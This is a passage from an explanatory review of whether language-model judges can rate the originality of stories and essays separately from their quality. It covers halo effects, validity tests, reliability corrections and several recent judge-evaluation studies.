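# Can language-model judges rate originality separately from quality?

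## What it means for a judge to score originality separately

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. People use model judges because they are cheap and can assess thousands of stories, essays or research ideas in the time a person needs for a handful. Some evaluations ask the judge to score each text separately for originality and quality, then report both scores as though each provided information the other didn't. Psychologists developed most of the tools for testing this assumption decades ago, for use with human raters.

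Originality is how uncommon and non-derivative a text's idea or approach is. Quality is how well the text does its job, which can mean coherence, craft, relevance, correctness or overall preference, depending on the study. Psychologists usually define creativity as originality plus effectiveness, so a single creativity score combines the two by design.

Suppose a judge has to score two short stories for originality and quality. In the first, an orphan learns on her birthday that she has magical powers, leaves for a hidden academy and defeats the headmaster who killed her parents. The sentences are clean and the pacing is steady. In the second, a clerk in a lost-property office has to return forgotten years to the people who lost them. The tense slips halfway through, two characters share a name by accident, and the story stops without an ending. A judge that scores originality separately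 might give the academy story 2 out of 5 for originality and 5 for quality, and the lost-property story 5 for originality and 2 for quality. A judge that gives the academy story 5 for both and the lost-property story 2 for both has in effect reported its quality score twice.

### How a model judge produces a score

In the simplest format, the prompt contains the text, a description of what to rate and a scale, often 1 to 5, and the judge returns a single score.

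In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks one of two texts, and many such choices produce a ranking. To get separate results for originality and quality, an evaluator has to ask two questions about every pair, because "which is better?" leaves the reason for the choice open. Pairs also put surface differences side by side. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used simple predictors to guess the labels in five public sets of judgments from surface form alone. Given both texts of a pair, the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The same sets looked sound when the predictors were given one text at a time.

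With a rubric, the judge gives a separate score for each of several named dimensions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges scored Brazilian exam-practice essays on the national exam's five official competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. For comparison, 11 of them also gave some of the essays a single overall score from 0 to 1000. Only a rubric or a pairwise comparison that asks about originality and quality separately can yield an originality score alongside a quality score. With a rubric, though, both scores usually appear a few words apart in the same response, which makes it easy for one to influence the other.

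### The halo effect

Human raters have the same trouble. When they rate several attributes of one person or piece of work, a general impression pulls the ratings toward one another. Thorndike named this the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He found it in superiors' ratings of army officers for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, even though the instructions emphatically told raters to estimate each of the four independently. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, repeats Thorndike's figures for one rater's scores of 137 aviation cadets, in which intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

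A correlation of 0.51 between ratings of intelligence and physique suggests a halo effect but does not prove one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that attributes may really go together. For example, people with pleasant personalities might be better looking on average. A rater's standards for two attributes can also favor the same people without either rating affecting the other. In their example, a football player admires a hearty manner and brawn, while a drama student admires wit and a lean build. If hearty people tend to be brawny and witty people tend to be lean, both raters' scores for likability and looks will be correlated.

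Nisbett and Wilson filmed a Belgian instructor with a marked accent giving two interviews, one warm and one cold, and showed one or the other to 118 students. Students who saw the warm interview liked him more (5.48 against 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most of them found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, and an overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound, and their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions. The students' overall impression of him therefore changed how they judged his looks, even though they had everything they needed to judge them separately.

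The students also did not notice this influence. Most denied that liking the man had affected their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version reported the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Instructing raters to judge independently is therefore weak evidence that they did, and so is their own assurance. It seems prudent to treat a model judge's written explanation of its scores with the same caution.

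Judgments of text can be biased, just as judgments of faces can. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay a higher mark when they believed an attractive woman had written it. The difference was largest when the essay was poor.

Model judges may behave similarly, since they learn from human writing and usually from human ratings too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases in invented management decisions and found each bias in at least some of the models. Those decisions were about budgets and strategy, though, so the findings may not apply to scoring texts.

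Sunkavalli's audit comes closer. The judges' five sub-scores had raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 with one another, and the human scores for the same essays gave 0.64. Sunkavalli does not count any of these correlations as halo, since a student who organises an argument well probably also writes decent sentences. To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality and each rater's harshness, subtracted the model's predictions from the scores, and correlated what remained across dimensions.

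A first comparison, between judges on Portuguese essays and trained human raters on English ones, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as people. When Sunkavalli had judges and humans rate the same English essays, the judges' median halo was lower than that of either human rater: 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one essay set, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on another. No judge exceeded the human with more halo on either set. The human figures depended heavily on the method, ranging from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli modelled the humans alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the model included the judges. Sunkavalli calls the comparison unresolved, which seems right. None of the dimensions rated was originality.

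Trained people do show halo, so their ratings are an imperfect baseline for a model judge. If people's originality and quality ratings of a set of stories correlate at 0.5, some of that correlation is halo and some arises because good writers often have good ideas. A judge whose two scores also correlate at 0.5 on those stories is behaving like the raters it replaces, while a judge at 0.9 is separating originality from quality less than they do.

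### Reading a correlation

Studies of judges often report a rank correlation, which compares how two sets of scores order the texts and ignores the size of the scores. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

Rank correlation has two common versions. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's coefficient is the share of text pairs that have the same order on both scores, minus the share that have opposite orders. Suppose a judge ranks five stories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for originality and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for quality. Two of the ten pairs are swapped, so Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 and Kendall's is 0.6. A Kendall figure from one study therefore should not be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another. Scores from 1 to 5 also produce many ties, which the usual formulas adjust for.

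Correlation doesn't measure how generous a judge is. In Sunkavalli's audit, the most lenient judge scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference on a 1000-point scale and the harshest scored them 189 points below it, yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. A judge can therefore score originality far too harshly and still rank texts by it well.

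### Two tests of separation

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, supplied the standard terms. A score has convergent validity when it agrees with an independent measure of the same thing, and discriminant validity when it is distinguishable from scores for other things. To test both, they measure at least two traits in at least two ways and put all the correlations in one matrix. Here the traits are originality and quality, and the model judge and human raters each score both, which gives four scores per text.

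Two comparisons within that matrix do most of the work:

- The target test. The judge's originality score must predict human originality ratings better than it predicts human quality ratings.
- The predictor test. The judge's originality score must predict human originality ratings better than the judge's quality score predicts them.

The table applies them to three imaginary judges, with invented numbers. In each case human originality and quality ratings correlate at about 0.5.

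| Correlation between | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's originality and human originality | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Judge's originality and human quality | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Judge's quality and human originality | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Judge's originality and judge's quality | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Judge A passes both tests. Judge B rates quality even when asked to rate originality, and it fails both tests. Its 0.33 correlation with human originality ratings would look like modest success if reported alone, but all of it could come from the link between originality and quality in the human ratings. Judge C assigns originality scores at random.

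Both tests are needed because a judge can pass either one without rating originality separately from quality. The target test compares two human ratings. If the people rating quality disagreed wildly with one another, nothing would predict their ratings well, and a judge could pass just because the human quality ratings were noisier than the originality ratings. The predictor test avoids this problem by comparing two of the judge's scores against the same human rating. But a judge with a mediocre originality score can pass it if its quality score is nearly useless, for example because almost every text gets a 5.

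### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise affects correlations in a predictable way. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects stable differences between texts, from 0 to 1. Random error adds to the spread of a score without adding to what it shares with another score, so it drags every correlation toward zero. The standard correction reverses this:

true r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

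Say a judge's originality and quality scores correlate at 0.80, and each has a reliability of 0.85. The square root of 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.85, and 0.80 / 0.85 is 0.94. Squaring the correlations shows how much this matters: the raw figure implies that the two scores share 64% of their variation, the corrected figure about 89% of the part that is not noise. At 0.94 the two scores are nearly one. (The formula belongs to ordinary correlation, and its use with rank correlations is an approximation.)

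The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. When both scores come from one response, their errors may well be correlated, and the correction then counts shared error as real overlap. That is acceptable here because shared error is part of why the scores merge. But it means that 0.94 describes the judge and doesn't measure how closely originality and quality are related in the texts.

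The harder problem is how to estimate the reliabilities. One way is to run the same prompt several times and see how much the scores vary, but Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, notes that this measures only the randomness of the model's sampling. Sunkavalli's data are consistent with this. At temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness, the cheaper judges reproduced their own scores with a dependability of 0.90 to 1.00. With a reliability of 0.98, the formula raises the observed correlation from 0.80 to 0.82, which still leaves some room between originality and quality. With a reliability of 0.85, which might come from rewording the instructions and checking whether the scores hold, the correlation rises to 0.94, which leaves almost none. A corrected correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports which reliability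 it used.

Reliability also depends on the texts. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, mark short science answers against ten-item checklists and computed a common reliability statistic on its verdicts. The statistic was 0.5223, and it was 0.5231 on error-free verdicts, so the judge's mistakes had almost no effect on the apparently poor reliability. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers vary more in how much they got right. The reliabilities in the correction therefore have to come from the same texts as the correlation.

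### Why a low correlation proves nothing alone

A judge that scored originality separately from quality would show a low correlation between the two scores. But Judge C, which gives random scores, also shows a low correlation, so distinguishing separate scoring from random scoring requires comparing the judge's originality scores with human originality ratings.

A ceiling effect, where scores are so close to the top of the scale that they no longer tell texts apart, does the same damage but is harder to notice. If 38 of forty stories get a 5 for quality and two get a 4, the correlation with originality depends entirely on where those two stories fall in the originality ranking. The correction helps little, because the reliability of such a score is very low and hard to estimate. With reliabilities of 0.85 for originality and 0.10 for quality, an observed correlation of 0.20 corrects to 0.69,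 a moderate overlap. If the quality score's reliability is really 0.05, the same correlation corrects to 0.97, which would mean the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

Stable scores don't show that a judge is measuring originality, since a judge that gives every text a 5 is perfectly stable. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges for this problem on a different property, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited the claims, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With the judges set to be about equally stable, verdicts changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them and stayed the same after 94.5% of the others.

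## How a judge's originality scores relate to its other scores

If a judge scores originality separately from quality, its originality scores should differ from its other scores and agree with people's ratings of originality. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, checked both on short stories. They drew 100 stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short premises. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote 20 stories each from another 100 premises in the same collection. Neither the human raters nor the judge saw labels showing who wrote each story.

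People and the judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, using the same definitions. Originality meant how rare the approach was, particularly whether the story avoided clichés found in other texts on the topic. Novelty meant whether the core idea was fresh or a rehash, which is nearly the same thing. Elaboration meant richness of detail, surprise meant an unexpected turn, and value meant whether the story was worth reading and had some literary quality. The others were authenticity, effectiveness, linguistic fluency, flexibility (variety of themes or viewpoints), usefulness (whether the story responded to its premise) and an overall creativity score.

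A group of 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities, completed 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story. The judge, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, scored everything three times.

In a pilot, Tutone and colleagues had the judge return all 11 scores in one response. The scores correlated highly with one another, and the judge could not tell a well-written but derivative story from a rough but inventive one. The judge that gives the academy story 5 for both originality and quality fails in the same way. Tutone and colleagues publish no figures from the pilot. For the main study, they scored each dimension in a separate call containing a general instruction, the definition of that dimension and the story, so that no score could influence another within a response.

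### What the scores looked like

The table shows average scores for seven of the 11 dimensions.

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Linguistic fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
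| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw no difference in originality between the two sets of stories, and they rated the model stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 dimensions, elaboration and authenticity. The judge rated the model stories significantly higher on all 11.

The judge also gave all 100 model stories a 5 for originality, so its scores can't show which of the five models writes the most original stories. The models tie on elaboration, linguistic fluency, value, effectiveness and creativity too. Perfect scores for linguistic fluency are believable, since these models rarely make grammatical mistakes, but it is much harder to believe that all 100 stories deserve a 5 for originality.

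Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the five writers belongs to the judge's model family, so the judge wasn't favoring its own stories. It may have favored text that resembles its own, or responded to polish and tidy structure, which the model stories probably had more of. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two sets of stories differ in premise, length and style as well as author.

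### Agreement with people

Because so many of the model stories had identical scores, Tutone and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and people on the human-written stories only, using Kendall's coefficient. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for creativity. For originality it was statistically significant but no higher than 0.30, and for novelty, effectiveness and usefulness it was not significant. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's surprise scores were essentially unrelated to whether people found a story surprising.

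Longer and more detailed stories score higher on elaboration, so it is the easiest dimension to see on the page, and it makes sense that a judge would match people best there. Seven of the 11 correlations were significant, though weak, so the claim in the paper's discussion section that the judge's scores "completely failed to correlate with human judgments" overstates the results.

Even a decent judge would probably show weak correlations here, because many of its scores are likely to be tied. Its average creativity score for the human stories was 4.90, which is what it would get by giving ten of the 100 stories a 4 and the rest a 5. Suppose it did so. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of stories, only the 900 with one story from each group would then have different scores. The study uses Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties, in this case by dividing by √(900 × 4,950), or about 2,111. Even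 if people rated exactly those ten stories lowest, the coefficient would be 900 / 2,111, or 0.43. Ties in the human ratings would raise this limit a little. The observed 0.23 is therefore about half of the maximum for a judge with such scores.

The ceiling doesn't explain everything. The judge's average for surprise was 4.77, and the same calculation with 23 stories at 4 gives a limit of about 0.60, far above the actual figure of 0.01.

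Noise in the human ratings also lowers the correlations. Each volunteer rated fewer than four stories on average, so any two stories were usually rated by different people, some harsher than others. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49, and a judge that measured originality without error would still correlate with that average at only 0.70. The 0.3 is a guess, but strangers don't agree closely about creative writing.

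### What the judge's creativity score followed

Tutone and colleagues also correlated the 11 scores with one another, once for people and once for the judge. This shows what each meant by "creativity" in practice. People's creativity ratings correlated with all ten other dimensions, and most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. That is close to the usual definition, originality plus effectiveness. (The same kind of matrix exists for human ratings of short Persian texts in *CLIN* (2026).)

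The judge's creativity score correlated most strongly with elaboration. It had no correlation with surprise or usefulness, and its correlations with the other dimensions were weaker than in people's ratings. The judge's novelty score was closer to its flexibility score than to its originality score, even though novelty and originality have almost the same definition.

The correlation between creativity and elaboration scores may mean that the judge mistakes detailed stories for creative ones, but a ceiling effect weakens this evidence. Creativity and elaboration averaged 4.90 and 4.86 on the human stories and exactly 5.00 on the model stories. The correlation therefore depends on the few human stories that lost a point on one or both dimensions, plus the general gap between human and model stories. A few very short or abandoned stories, which are common on Reddit, could produce it.

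Usefulness is defined as whether a story answers its premise, but the judge's prompt template has a slot for the story and none for the premise, so the judge had to infer the premise. This could explain why its usefulness scores were unrelated to its creativity scores and agreed poorly with people's.

### Originality and predictable wording

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token given what came before. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

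perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model assigns the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty.

Tutone and colleagues found that all 11 of the judge's scores went down as perplexity went up. The relation was moderate for originality and novelty but weak for surprise and creativity. So the judge tended to give higher originality scores to stories with more predictable wording, the reverse of what one might expect.

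It is easy to read too much into this finding, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not how original the ideas are. The lost-property story could use plain, predictable sentences for a very unusual idea, while a dull story full of spelling mistakes would have high perplexity. People also gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories on nearly every dimension (−0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration), so the judge shares this tendency with human readers. The correlation between perplexity and the judge's scores was negative for the human stories but very weakly positive for the model stories.

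It's also unclear which model produced the perplexity figures. The paper identifies it as the judge in the results section but as Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from the same family, in the methods section.

Still, low perplexity is known to go with higher quality ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared perplexity with prompted judges on eight public datasets with human ratings, using models that are now old. For criteria about how well a text reads, such as linguistic fluency, perplexity agreed with human ratings better than the prompted judges did (0.51 against 0.44). On two datasets of stories, it agreed less well than judges given a full rubric (0.24 against 0.32, and 0.28 against 0.34). An originality score that rises as perplexity falls therefore moves in the direction expected of a quality score.

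Counting rare phrases does not measure originality any better. Tutone and colleagues also tried the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text's wording is absent from a huge collection of web text. It correlated with people's creativity ratings at 0.07 and with none of their other ratings above 0.11, so readers evidently don't judge a story's creativity by whether its phrases are new.

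### How far the design can carry the results

The study used only one, fairly old judge. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not test whether newer proprietary models behave the same way. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the same Llama model was the only one of 12 judges that scored Portuguese essays above the human reference, but it scored English essays below the human raters by about 19% of the scale. Its generous scoring of stories might therefore not carry over to other judges, or even to other texts.

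The wording of the scale may have worsened the ceiling effect. In the judge's prompt, a 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect" and a 1 meant no evidence or direct counter-evidence. A judge that follows this literally will give a 5 to any story with one clearly original feature. The score then measures how sure the judge is that the story has some originality, not how original the story is.

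The two groups of stories also came from different premises. If the 100 premises for the models were more inspiring, the model stories would have an advantage unrelated to who wrote them. Both samples were random, so the difference in premises probably has little effect on the averages. The length instruction probably matters more, because the models had to write between 200 and 500 words while the Reddit users could write at any length.

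Translation could also have affected the ratings. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and each story was available in Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so volunteers who chose Italian read them in a model's wording. The translation may have smoothed out mistakes, which could have narrowed the gap in quality that people saw.

Even allowing for these problems, the originality score fails, because a judge that gives the same score to 100 different stories hasn't told them apart on originality, whatever people would have thought of them. The problems do weaken the evidence on what the judge's creativity score means.

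### Why separate calls can give distinct scores that are not valid

Scoring each dimension in a separate call solves only one problem, which is that the judge can copy a score from earlier in its response. The scores may then become less correlated, which looks like discriminant validity.

But scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the texts. On the human stories, the judge's scores averaged 4.68 for originality and 4.20 for novelty. The two definitions are close to synonyms, and people's average scores were only 0.10 apart (3.13 and 3.03). The definition of novelty mentions "a rehash of well-known and overused concepts", and that phrase may prompt the judge to score more harshly. If so, the judge's two scores differ because of how the definitions are worded.

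Separate calls also don't remove the judge's general preferences. All 11 calls used the same judge model, and all 11 scores were higher for the model stories. If the judge favors a certain kind of prose, it can give that prose a higher score for originality in one call and for value in another. If this raises both scores to 5.00, the correlation between them is undefined, so a check for high correlations won't detect the problem.

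Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings, as the target test does, can expose such problems. Earlier work on summaries, cited in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026), found judges that fail this test because their score for one dimension correlated better with human ratings of a different dimension than with ratings of the intended one. The 2026 paper warns that a score can pass the test, by correlating best with human ratings of its own dimension, and still depend on the others. For example, a judge's originality score might correlate at 0.50 with human ratings of originality and 0.40 with human ratings of quality, and still go up whenever someone fixes the grammar.

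The agreement figures in Tutone and colleagues compare each judge score with the human score of the same name. The 0.31 for elaboration shows some convergent validity, but the figures don't show whether the judge's originality score would have predicted people's ratings of value or linguistic fluency just as well.

### Halo in essay scoring

Sunkavalli's audit has the numbers that the story pilot lacks, and it directly compares joint and separate calls. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting data.

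The statistical model behind Sunkavalli's halo figures assumes that the log-odds of a score in category k, as opposed to the category just below it, are

essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − step difficulty

with each term estimated from the full set of scores. (The repetition effect allows for differences between the three rounds in which each judge scored every essay.) The halo figure is the average correlation between the standardized residuals (actual score minus expected score) for the ten possible pairs of the five competencies. If a judge gives an essay 160 on every competency where the model expects 120, all five residuals are positive, and many such essays produce a high figure. If the judge's deviations differ from one competency to the next, the figure is near zero.

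The model has only one quality term per essay. If a judge likes an essay more than the rest of the panel does, for good reasons or bad, it will have positive residuals on all five competencies, and the statistic will count that as halo.

Halo on the Portuguese essays averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Llama 4 Maverick had 0.16 and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.38. The pre-registered hypothesis was that judges would exceed trained human raters by more than 0.10, and they exceeded the human baseline of 0.148 by 0.116. That baseline was an average over two sets of English essays, with human halo of 0.00 to 0.07 on one and 0.26 on the other.

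Sunkavalli ran the second comparison, in which judges and people scored the same English essays, after seeing the result of the first, and admits that they might not have run another check if the first result had clearly contradicted the hypothesis.

The test of separate calls is more useful for originality scoring. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with one call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This supports Tutone and colleagues' decision to abandon the joint prompt, especially as their judge was one of the four with the most halo. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem in joint prompts, rubric interference, where the judgment on one rubric item changes with the other items in the prompt even though the text stays the same.

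About half of the halo remained when each question was asked in a separate call. Some of it may reflect each judge's overall taste in essays, which separate calls don't remove. Sunkavalli also reports that separate calls did not improve agreement with human scores.

In the main study, judges with less halo tended to agree with people slightly better, but agreement ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across all 12 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite were at opposite ends of the halo range, yet their total scores correlated with the human totals at 0.51 and 0.50.

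The essay results can show roughly how much joint prompts pull scores together, but not whether a judge recognizes originality. All five competencies are aspects of doing the exam task well, so a judge that confuses two of them is still measuring quality, while a judge that confuses originality with one of them is no longer measuring originality. Exam essays also follow a set format, which leaves students little reason to be original. Finally, a judge can assess grammar or organization from the essay alone, but originality depends on what other people have written.

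### Judges that agree on attributes and disagree on winners

The strongest evidence that judges can distinguish between dimensions comes from pairwise comparisons. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses, mostly answers from AI assistants, from 17 public datasets. For each pair, 21 judges picked an overall winner and also chose which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including creativity, novelty, originality and "phrasing originality". The judges compared the responses on each attribute in a separate call and repeated each call with the responses in the opposite order, for 182.7 million calls in total.

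The main finding is that two judges that picked different winners still agreed on which response had more of an attribute 85.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for two judges that picked the same winner. These figures exclude two small models that chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, but the judges disagreed about which quality mattered more.

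This is hard to reconcile with a strong halo effect. If a judge's attribute ratings merely followed its overall preference, two judges that picked opposite winners would also disagree about originality, clarity and every other favorable attribute. The single-attribute figures, which cover all 21 judges, allow a rough check.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Drop in points |
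|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 1.0 |
| Novelty | 88.3% | 86.7% | 1.6 |
| Creativity | 92.1% | 90.0% | 2.1 |
| Originality | 84.2% | 80.1% | 4.1 |
| Phrasing originality | 73.9% | 68.4% | 5.5 |
| Coherence | 90.9% | 78.0% | 12.9 |
| Linguistic fluency | 85.6% | 71.3% | 14.3 |
| Correctness of final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% | 25.9 |

Judgments of originality, novelty and creativity barely depended on which response a judge preferred overall, while judgments of coherence, linguistic fluency and correctness depended on it a good deal. This dependence could arise because a judge's overall preference influences its view of an attribute, or because its view of the attribute decides its preference. In either case, the weak dependence for originality means that it was only loosely connected to overall preference.

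One reason for the loose connection is that originality hardly mattered to the judges' choices. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each judge that predicted its overall winner from its judgments on 87 attributes. On a scale where the average attribute has a weight of 1, originality had a weight of 0.45 and ranked 80th, while correctness of the final answer had a weight of 3.94. Overlapping attributes such as novelty and creativity share weight in such a regression, so originality may matter somewhat more than its weight suggests. It would probably matter much more in judging short stories, which would make the halo effect stronger.

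The high agreement also depends on a strict filter. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute judgment only if the judge picked the same response in both orders. For originality, both judges in a pair passed this filter in only about 20% of the comparisons where they had chosen different winners. Of the 87 attributes, originality ranked fourth from last for consistency when the order changed, and phrasing originality ranked last. When Cao and colleagues dropped the filter and used a single reading, average agreement across all attributes was 76.5%, about the same as the 76.7% agreement on winners. So judges agree on which response is more original in clear cases, but in most comparisons where they choose different winners, at least one judge has no stable view of originality.

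Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. In a small human study in the same paper, seven people rated 23 selected pairs on two or three attributes each. Their agreement was 92.3% on attributes and 62.1% on winners, so people can also agree on attributes while preferring different responses. The study does not show that the judges' originality judgments match human ones.

The judges may all be using the same wrong cue to judge originality. They agreed about verbosity more than 92% of the time regardless of which response they preferred, because it is easy to see which of two texts is longer. If they treat the longer or more elaborate response as the more original one, they will also agree about originality, and their originality judgments will look independent of their overall preferences even though they measure length.

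## Experiments that change the judge's instructions

To find out how much of the overlap between a judge's originality and quality scores comes from the prompt, researchers can keep the texts fixed and change only the instructions. Any difference in the scores then comes from the new instructions or from the judge's randomness, and running the same prompt twice shows how large the randomness is. Correlations among the scores don't isolate the prompt's effect.

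### Several scores in one response

A judge that scores several dimensions in one response can see its earlier scores when it writes the later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested how much the earlier scores affect the later ones. It used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, to score SummEval, a public set of machine-written news summaries that experts rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

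GPT-4 scored the four dimensions in that order in a single response, each from 1 to 10. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, after people's tendency to base an estimate on a number they have just seen.

The gap between the two correlations probably overstates the effect. Experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and a ceiling like that lowers any correlation. GPT-4 might also confuse coherence with consistency when it rates them in separate calls, in which case part of the 0.979 correlation is not caused by anchoring.

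Changing the order of the dimensions gives cleaner evidence. GPT-3.5 scored all four dimensions in one response, with coherence in a different position each time. Its agreement with the experts on coherence (Kendall's coefficient) was 0.400 when coherence came first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it came second, third and fourth. The summaries and the definition of coherence stayed the same, so the scores written earlier presumably caused the drop. But the drop was small, and agreement was slightly higher in the fourth position than in the third.

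Stureborg and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the summaries without seeing the articles. Agreement with experts on relevance, meaning whether a summary picked out the right content, fell from 0.330 to 0.183. Surprisingly, it didn't fall to zero, although nobody can properly judge relevance without the article. GPT-3.5 was probably picking up other features that go along with relevance, such as good writing. An originality score could agree with human ratings in the same way, even if the judge couldn't tell which texts were unusual.

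The order effect also appears in newer models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, on 96 short stories and 400 news summaries. The judges scored each story on six criteria, including surprise, in one prompt, and Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria through 12 orders. Changing the order alone shifted the scores by a statistically significant amount.

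The best recent evidence suggests that scoring each criterion in a separate call mostly doesn't make the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three small, recent models on 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks with human labels. Each judge scored every text twice, once with the whole rubric in one prompt and once with a separate call for each criterion. To measure randomness, the researchers also repeated the whole-rubric prompts for about a tenth of the texts.

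| Judge | Verdicts that differed between formats | Verdicts that differed on a rerun | Accuracy gain from the whole rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 0.3 |

The format changed more verdicts than a rerun did, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The whole rubric was slightly more accurate for Luna and Gemini, and that advantage came from a single benchmark of essays by English learners. Without that benchmark, the differences were −0.5, −0.7 and 1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. The two formats ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain some of the changed verdicts.

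Separate calls halved the halo in Sunkavalli's essay scores, but reducing halo doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Well-organized essays usually have decent grammar too, so a judge whose organization score influences its grammar score loses little accuracy on most essays. It loses accuracy on texts that are strong on one dimension and weak on another, like the lost-property story, and ordinary benchmarks may contain few such texts. None of the seven benchmarks tests originality, so the results provide little evidence of how much a joint prompt would distort an originality score. The only direct report is from a pilot by Tutone and colleagues, who dropped their joint prompt because its scores didn't clearly separate the dimensions.

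### Telling the judge to reward originality

If a judge can tell originality from general quality, an instruction to reward originality should change which texts win. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) partly test this for marketing in *Creativity Benchmark*. They had 16 models write short responses to briefs for 100 brands, in three categories: insights (a surprising observation about a brand's customers or market), ideas (a campaign concept) and wild ideas (an unconventional campaign concept). 678 people, mostly advertising and marketing professionals, compared 11,012 pairs of anonymous responses and picked the one they preferred.

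Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared the same pairs under three system prompts:

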